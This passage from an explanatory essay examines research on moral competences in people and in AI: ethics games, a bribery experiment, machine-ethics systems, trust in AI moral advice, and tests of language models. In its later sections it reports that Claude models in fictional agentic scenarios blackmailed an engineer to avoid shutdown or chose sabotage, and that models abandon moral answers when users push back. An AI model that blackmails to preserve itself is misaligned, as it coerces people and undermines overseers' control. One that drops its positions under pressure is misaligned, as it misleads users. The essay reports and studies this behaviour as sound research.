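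The finding that prompts and nudges didn't help is easier to interpret. Everyone in that comparison played the game and took the questionnaire twice, so practice with the questions can't explain the result. If participants were randomly assigned, the prompts and nudges were probably ineffective.

The reason is less clear. At the Zurich conference in 2020, the game consultant Celia Hodent described a study, which the conference report does not identify, in which adding a reflection task eliminated an improvement. She suggested that people find it uncomfortable to examine their own biases. Prompts may also interrupt a game when the player is absorbed in it. Reflection does seem to help with moral reasoning. In 1985 Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma reviewed 55 studies of moral education and found that discussing dilemmas improved scores on the Defining Issues Test, especially in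 programmes that lasted several weeks. Perhaps people learn to reason by discussing cases and learn to notice by practising, as Narvaez and Lapsley's comparison with expertise would suggest, but the *uFin* experiment did not measure both.

Later work has extended the approach but has not settled whether it works. Leuphana University in Germany developed *CO-BOLD*, a game about the responsible use of AI in business. Its designers include moral resoluteness among its aims, in the form of speaking up about problems. They cite a meta-analysis of research-ethics training in which courses that had people imagine acting in difficult situations improved sensitivity and behaviour more than other approaches did. In *Innovations That Inspire* (2024), a showcase by the business school accreditation body AACSB, the university reports positive results from early use of the game in its teaching. Because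 the developers are assessing their own game, this is weak evidence that students became more willing to speak up. *Using Serious Games for Learning Business Ethics* (2025) reports cultural differences in how learners respond to such games, for example between Anglo and Confucian cultures, so a game that works in Zurich may work less well elsewhere.

### Commitment when honesty costs money

People can easily claim to be honest on a questionnaire about values, so Tanner, Linder and Sohn (2022), in *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?*, gave participants a financial reason to be corrupt. They recruited 225 students at a French business school and used an online survey to measure two traits that they treated as signs of moral commitment. One was how far a student held integrity as a protected value. The other was Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity,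 fairness, modesty and avoidance of greed. About three weeks later, each student played an anonymous game in a randomly assigned role, as a "private citizen", a "public official" or an "other member of society".

Citizens and officials each started with 35 units of play money, and other members of society with 25. Three units were worth one euro. A citizen could offer an official a bribe of 1 to 20 units in return for a favour worth 16. Making an offer cost the citizen 1 unit, and accepting it cost the official 5. If they agreed on a bribe of 6 units, the citizen finished with 35 − 1 + 16 − 6 = 44 units and the official with 35 − 5 + 6 = 36. Both gained, but every other member of society in the session lost money.

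Of the 76 students playing citizens, 79 per cent offered a bribe, and 83 per cent of the 76 playing officials were willing to accept one. The other members of society finished with an average of €5.54 from the game, compared with the €8.33 they would have kept if nobody had paid a bribe.

Students who rated bribery as more outrageous and blameworthy in the survey were less likely to offer or accept bribes, as were those who scored higher on Honesty-Humility. These relationships held when the researchers took account of greed, competitiveness and willingness to take risks, but they were weak, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.16. Outrage mainly predicted who would refuse a bribe, while Honesty-Humility mainly predicted who would not offer one. This difference may be due to chance, because with groups of 76 the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.31 or stronger.

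The survey measured protected values in two ways. The first, students' reactions to two stories about bribery at work, predicted behaviour, but this shows little more than that people who condemn bribery are somewhat less likely to engage in it. The second asked whether one should never sacrifice integrity, whatever the benefits. This is much closer to the definition of a protected value, yet the answers barely correlated with bribery (−0.04). That is awkward for Tanner and Christen, who treat refusing such trade-offs as a mark of strong commitment.

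Tanner, Linder and Sohn acknowledge that they measured commitment without trying to change it, so they can't show that it caused anyone to refuse a bribe. They still recommend that companies consider moral values when filling jobs that attract bribes, such as procurement manager. With correlations this weak, an employer would often misjudge applicants, who would also have an incentive to exaggerate their outrage. They also suggest using ethical nudges to remind employees of moral standards. The *uFin* result doesn't rule out that such reminders work, since they might influence employees' decisions even if they taught them nothing.

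### From test scores to conduct at work

The bribery game comes closest to measuring moral conduct, because students had to give up real money to stay honest. But the sums were only a few euros, and nobody risked punishment or a bad reputation. Students in later semesters were more likely to offer bribes, although they had probably had more teaching on ethics. The researchers tentatively suggest that these students had more experience with economic games and were readier to maximise their payment. If so, some of them may have seen the bribe as a move in a game rather than a moral choice. Players of *uFin* and *uMed* can also see their choices this way, and they have even less at stake.

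Questionnaires are easier to standardise than games, but they prompt people. A nurse on a ward has to work out which considerations apply without being given a list of eleven to choose from. A game can let players notice a problem for themselves, so it is a promising way to measure moral sensitivity if researchers can link behaviour in the game to behaviour outside it.

Colleagues could supply some of that link. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, discuss personality changes in patients who receive brain implants, mostly for Parkinson's disease. They cite a study in which 22 per cent of patients reported a change in their own personality, while caregivers reported a change in 44 per cent of patients. The standard scales used in that study did not adequately capture the changes. Yet this research rarely includes reports from people who know the patient.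 A doctor who stops noticing patients' worries might also be unaware of the change, and the nurses on the ward might be better judges.

The value-sensitivity test, the *uFin* experiment and the bribery game each measured a single competence, and none of them followed people at work. According to the University of Zurich's descriptions, Tanner's projects also tend to study the competences separately. One is about "moral efficacy", the ability to make the right decision in difficult conflicts at work, and whether a few simple questions are enough to help people decide well. This should produce better evidence on moral problem solving, but separate studies can't test the framework's central claim about commitment. To test it, researchers would need to score the same people on all five competences before and after an attempt to raise their commitment. A year later, they could ask colleagues which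 of those people had spoken up when something was wrong.

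## What Christen's AI research says about moral capacities in machines

Besides his work on moral intelligence, Christen has studied robots and artificial intelligence, but he seems to have kept the two subjects apart. A search found no text in which he applies the five competences to machines. He and his colleagues have instead studied how programmers build ethical theories into software, how people respond to moral advice from an AI, and who should be responsible for the outcome. The comparisons below between the competences and machines are therefore an outside interpretation that neither he nor Tanner has endorsed.

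### Ethical machines before language models

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines able to act in morally appropriate ways. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer, Christen and colleagues reviewed what the field had built so far. They searched eight databases, which returned 706 results, and kept 37. Following up related work brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines. A paper qualified only if ethical behaviour was its main focus and it described a system in enough detail for someone to build it. They excluded pure theory and models of human moral decision making that a programmer could not implement, which would probably have ruled out Tanner and Christen's own framework.

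They classified each system by its ethical theory, its technology, and non-technical choices, such as how its makers had evaluated it and whether programmers wrote the principles themselves ("top-down") or let the system learn from examples ("bottom-up"). Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged which ethical theory each system used.

Fifteen systems followed rules or duties and nine weighed consequences. Two treated each case as unique, an approach called particularism, and most of the rest mixed theories or left the choice to the user. No system relied on virtue ethics alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that virtue ethics is hard to program because it describes character rather than actions. Moral commitment would be hard to program for the same reason.

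Most teams worked top-down, and only about 10 per cent relied purely on learning. More than half gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. In about three-quarters of the systems, a person had to prepare the input by hand. A system like this for hospital discharges might need a nurse to enter "lives alone: yes" before it could reason about that fact, so the moral sensitivity would come from the nurse.

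Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended combining several ethical theories with the norms that domain experts accept. They wanted those experts to help assemble typical cases for testing, because machine ethics had no benchmarks and no agreement on what a correct output would be. They also asked developers to publish their code and to build systems that explain their decisions. They discussed giving up on autonomous moral decisions and building systems that support human ones instead.

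They called the systems "ethical machines", meaning machines with some ethical theory built in. They avoided the popular term "artificial moral agent" because philosophers disagree about what an agent is. Kenneth Himma holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules. He thinks this takes consciousness, which existing machines do not appear to have. Under James Moor's looser scheme, an aircraft autopilot is an "implicit ethical agent" because its design involves safety, though it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent.

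### Moral advice from a human and from an AI

Decision support helps only if people use the advice sensibly. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, compared how people treat moral advice from an AI and from a human expert. They recruited 428 people online to play drone operators in a simulation. Some participants had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that the wreckage might kill people below. They had 30 seconds to choose between three locations, for example:

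- an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people
- a 51 per cent chance of saving 87 people
- a 48 per cent chance of saving 92 people.

The first option is the most likely to succeed, but the second saves more people on average (0.51 × 87 ≈ 44, compared with 0.83 × 34 ≈ 28). Half of each expert's recommendations were for the option most likely to succeed, and the other half were for the option that saves the most people on average. Neither expert ever gave clearly bad advice.

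Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert. In one version of the experiment, the expert only advised ("human in the loop"). In the other, the expert decided and the participant could veto the decision ("human on the loop").

| Average result | Human expert | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the expert's ability | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
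| Moral responsibility for the harm (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |
| Participants who rejected the advice, third decision | 46% | 39% |
| Participants who rejected the advice, fourth decision | 43% | 38% |

Participants thought the AI was more capable but less moral than the human, and by the third decision they followed its advice slightly more often. The first two decisions showed no significant difference, so the claim in the paper's summary that people accepted the AI's advice more often is a little too strong. Participants also assigned some responsibility to the AI's programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81).

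The moral trust scores leave out participants who marked a word such as "sincere" as not applicable to the expert. On average, about 121 people did this for each moral word when rating the AI, compared with about 45 when rating the human. Many participants apparently thought moral trust didn't apply to the AI, rather than seeing it as an untrustworthy adviser.

Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the version in which the expert advised and the one in which it decided. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that designers should worry less about control and more about how AI can improve human moral decisions, as long as a human carries the responsibility. The experiment only weakly supports worrying less about control. Participants in both versions could overrule the expert and knew that they were ultimately responsible, so the difference between the versions was small, as the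 researchers point out. Because neither expert made an obvious mistake, the experiment also did not show whether participants would have caught one.

Other experiments found more resistance. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with 2,604 people, in which participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Even when they agreed with the AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human. The drone task may have looked like a calculation because it involved probabilities and head counts, and people may be happier to leave calculations to a machine.

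### Who should stay in charge

In an earlier white paper for the Swiss defence procurement agency, *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) proposed a procedure for officials to ethically evaluate the robots they buy for armies, police forces and rescue services. Officials apply one set of criteria to every robot with enough autonomy, and a second set if its designers meant it to harm people or destroy objects. They rate each criterion green, amber or red, or grey if it doesn't apply. Amber includes cases too uncertain to rate credibly. Christen and colleagues expected a robot's behaviour to be harder to assess than its physical safeguards, especially if its software learns.

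Officials may deploy a robot with any number of red ratings, but the more red and amber ratings it gets, the stronger their justification must be. One concern in the second set is whether an armed robot can comply with norms such as human rights. Even on this concern, officials make the moral decision, and the robot's compliance is evidence they consider.

In a 2023 opinion paper, *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and two colleagues again held that humans should keep moral responsibility for life-and-death decisions. But soldiers, police officers and rescuers often decide under stress and with little information, so the paper also discusses having an AI system control the humans. Keeping humans responsible does not settle how much a machine should do, because a person who is responsible for a decision can still need something to check it.

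### Language models and the problem of noticing

The survey and the drone experiment both predate ChatGPT. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text and can discuss almost any moral problem in ordinary words, so nobody has to prepare the input by hand. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that researchers still do some of this preparation, because most tests use short, tidy stories in which nearly every detail is morally relevant.

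Kilov and colleagues gave twelve published stories of this kind to six models from 2024 and early 2025. They asked each model to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer for each story. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four of them.

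For a second experiment, the team prepared twelve unpublished stories that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the humans at identifying what mattered. The researchers converted the comparisons into a score, β, where the chance that a model's answer beats the human one is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β on this task fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which lowered that chance from about 53 per cent to about 41 per cent. The models did about as well as the humans at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

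The drop is real but modest, and the change in the stories may not explain all of it. The human answers in the second experiment came from new people, who may have written better ones. GPT-4o, which still did well, had also helped to rewrite the stories. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that they have no special skill at such tasks or that the judges couldn't recognise it. All six models are now old, so the lasting lesson is about test design, and it also applies to the Zurich value-sensitivity test.

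In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. A model might perform well because its training text included the test questions and experts' commentary on them.

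According to UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of a co-author's university, the roadmap recommends testing models with unfamiliar questions whose details researchers can vary. For example, a model's answer about lying to one's spouse should change if the lie is part of a surprise party, but not if only the day of the week changes. The roadmap also recommends varying the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. Cultural differences are harder to address, and the roadmap suggests they may require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

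### From giving advice to behaving well

People who reason well about other people's dilemmas don't always act well themselves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in models made by their company, Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly when acting as agents in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took the unethical option.

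Training on examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. The team then tried conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour.

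The quality of the advice mattered greatly. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to follow. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

This is stronger causal evidence than the *uFin* experiment provides about people, because the researchers could train copies of the same model on different material and compare them. It also shows that training in moral advice can change what a model does when it has tools and a goal of its own. But the scenarios were fictional and covered only a few kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

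### The five competences and the machine studies

Programmers usually gave the machines in the 2020 survey a **moral compass** by writing a theory into them. Anthropic's researchers supply one through training, and they have tested whether models adopt it. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But a model could give different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so it is not clear that the model had accepted the document as its own standard.

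Kilov and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing **moral sensitivity**, but they told the models to look for morally relevant features. Nobody told the junior doctor in the discharge case to do that. Anthropic did not tell the models that its scenarios were about ethics, but the chance to blackmail someone is hard to miss. A better test would give a model a long, routine task in which one detail matters morally, and see whether the model raises it.

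The evidence on **moral problem solving** is better, because Kilov and colleagues had people judge how well the models weighed considerations and reached conclusions. They did not examine whether a model can find a solution that nobody has mentioned, as the junior doctor did when she thought of the home-care service. The drone experiment did not test an AI's ability to solve moral problems, because the researchers wrote the advice themselves.

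Anthropic's scenarios resemble tests of **moral commitment**, because the model's assigned goal conflicts with an ethical standard. If commitment works in machines as Tanner and Christen think it works in people, training that reduces blackmail should also make a model better at detecting moral issues. Researchers could check this by testing a model on Kilov and colleagues' second set of stories before and after the advice training. That would be far easier than following employees for a year, although a positive result would not show that human commitment works in the same way.

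**Moral resoluteness** looks weak in some models. According to *Google DeepMind wants to know if chatbots are just virtue signaling*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, models may reverse a moral answer when a user disagrees. But a machine can also be too resolute. A model should keep refusing to help with a fraud however often the user asks, but it should accept its operators' legitimate decision to shut it down. After the advice training, one model rejected blackmail and accepted its own decommissioning. To apply the term to a machine under human control, Tanner and Christen would need to say which obstacles the machine ought to respect.

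### Whether human terms fit machines

One objection to applying the framework's terms to machines is that psychologists developed the relevant tests for people. Researchers can interpret a person's score on the Defining Issues Test because they have compared many people's scores with their education and conduct. A model's training data may include the test and the literature about it, so its score may not mean the same thing. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes many evaluations that adapt instruments made for people, and reports that researchers disagree about what moral competence is. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that nobody can say whether AI could improve people morally until moral competence is clearly defined.

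Labels can also overstate a result. Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes a study that aimed to determine four models' "ethical-moral intelligence" by comparing their answers to ethical dilemmas with human answers. The models' answers are evidence of performance in the roadmap's sense, but they cover only a small part of what Tanner and Christen mean by moral intelligence, which includes acting on the answer.

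Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They suggest that under another name, the model falls back on expectations about AI learned from its original training text, including science fiction. A psychologist might instead attribute the result to moral identity, since the model behaved better when cast as the character it had learned to be, but the researchers' explanation accounts for the result without assuming that the model cares about being good.

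Moral sensitivity and moral problem solving can be defined by success at a task, so it is still reasonable to call a model good or bad at them if the test is sound. Commitment and resoluteness are harder to apply to models because Tanner and Christen explain them through motivation, pride, guilt and self-control. Until researchers know whether models have anything that plays those roles, it is safer to report only the behaviour, for example that a model chose blackmail or sabotage in about 1 per cent of trials.
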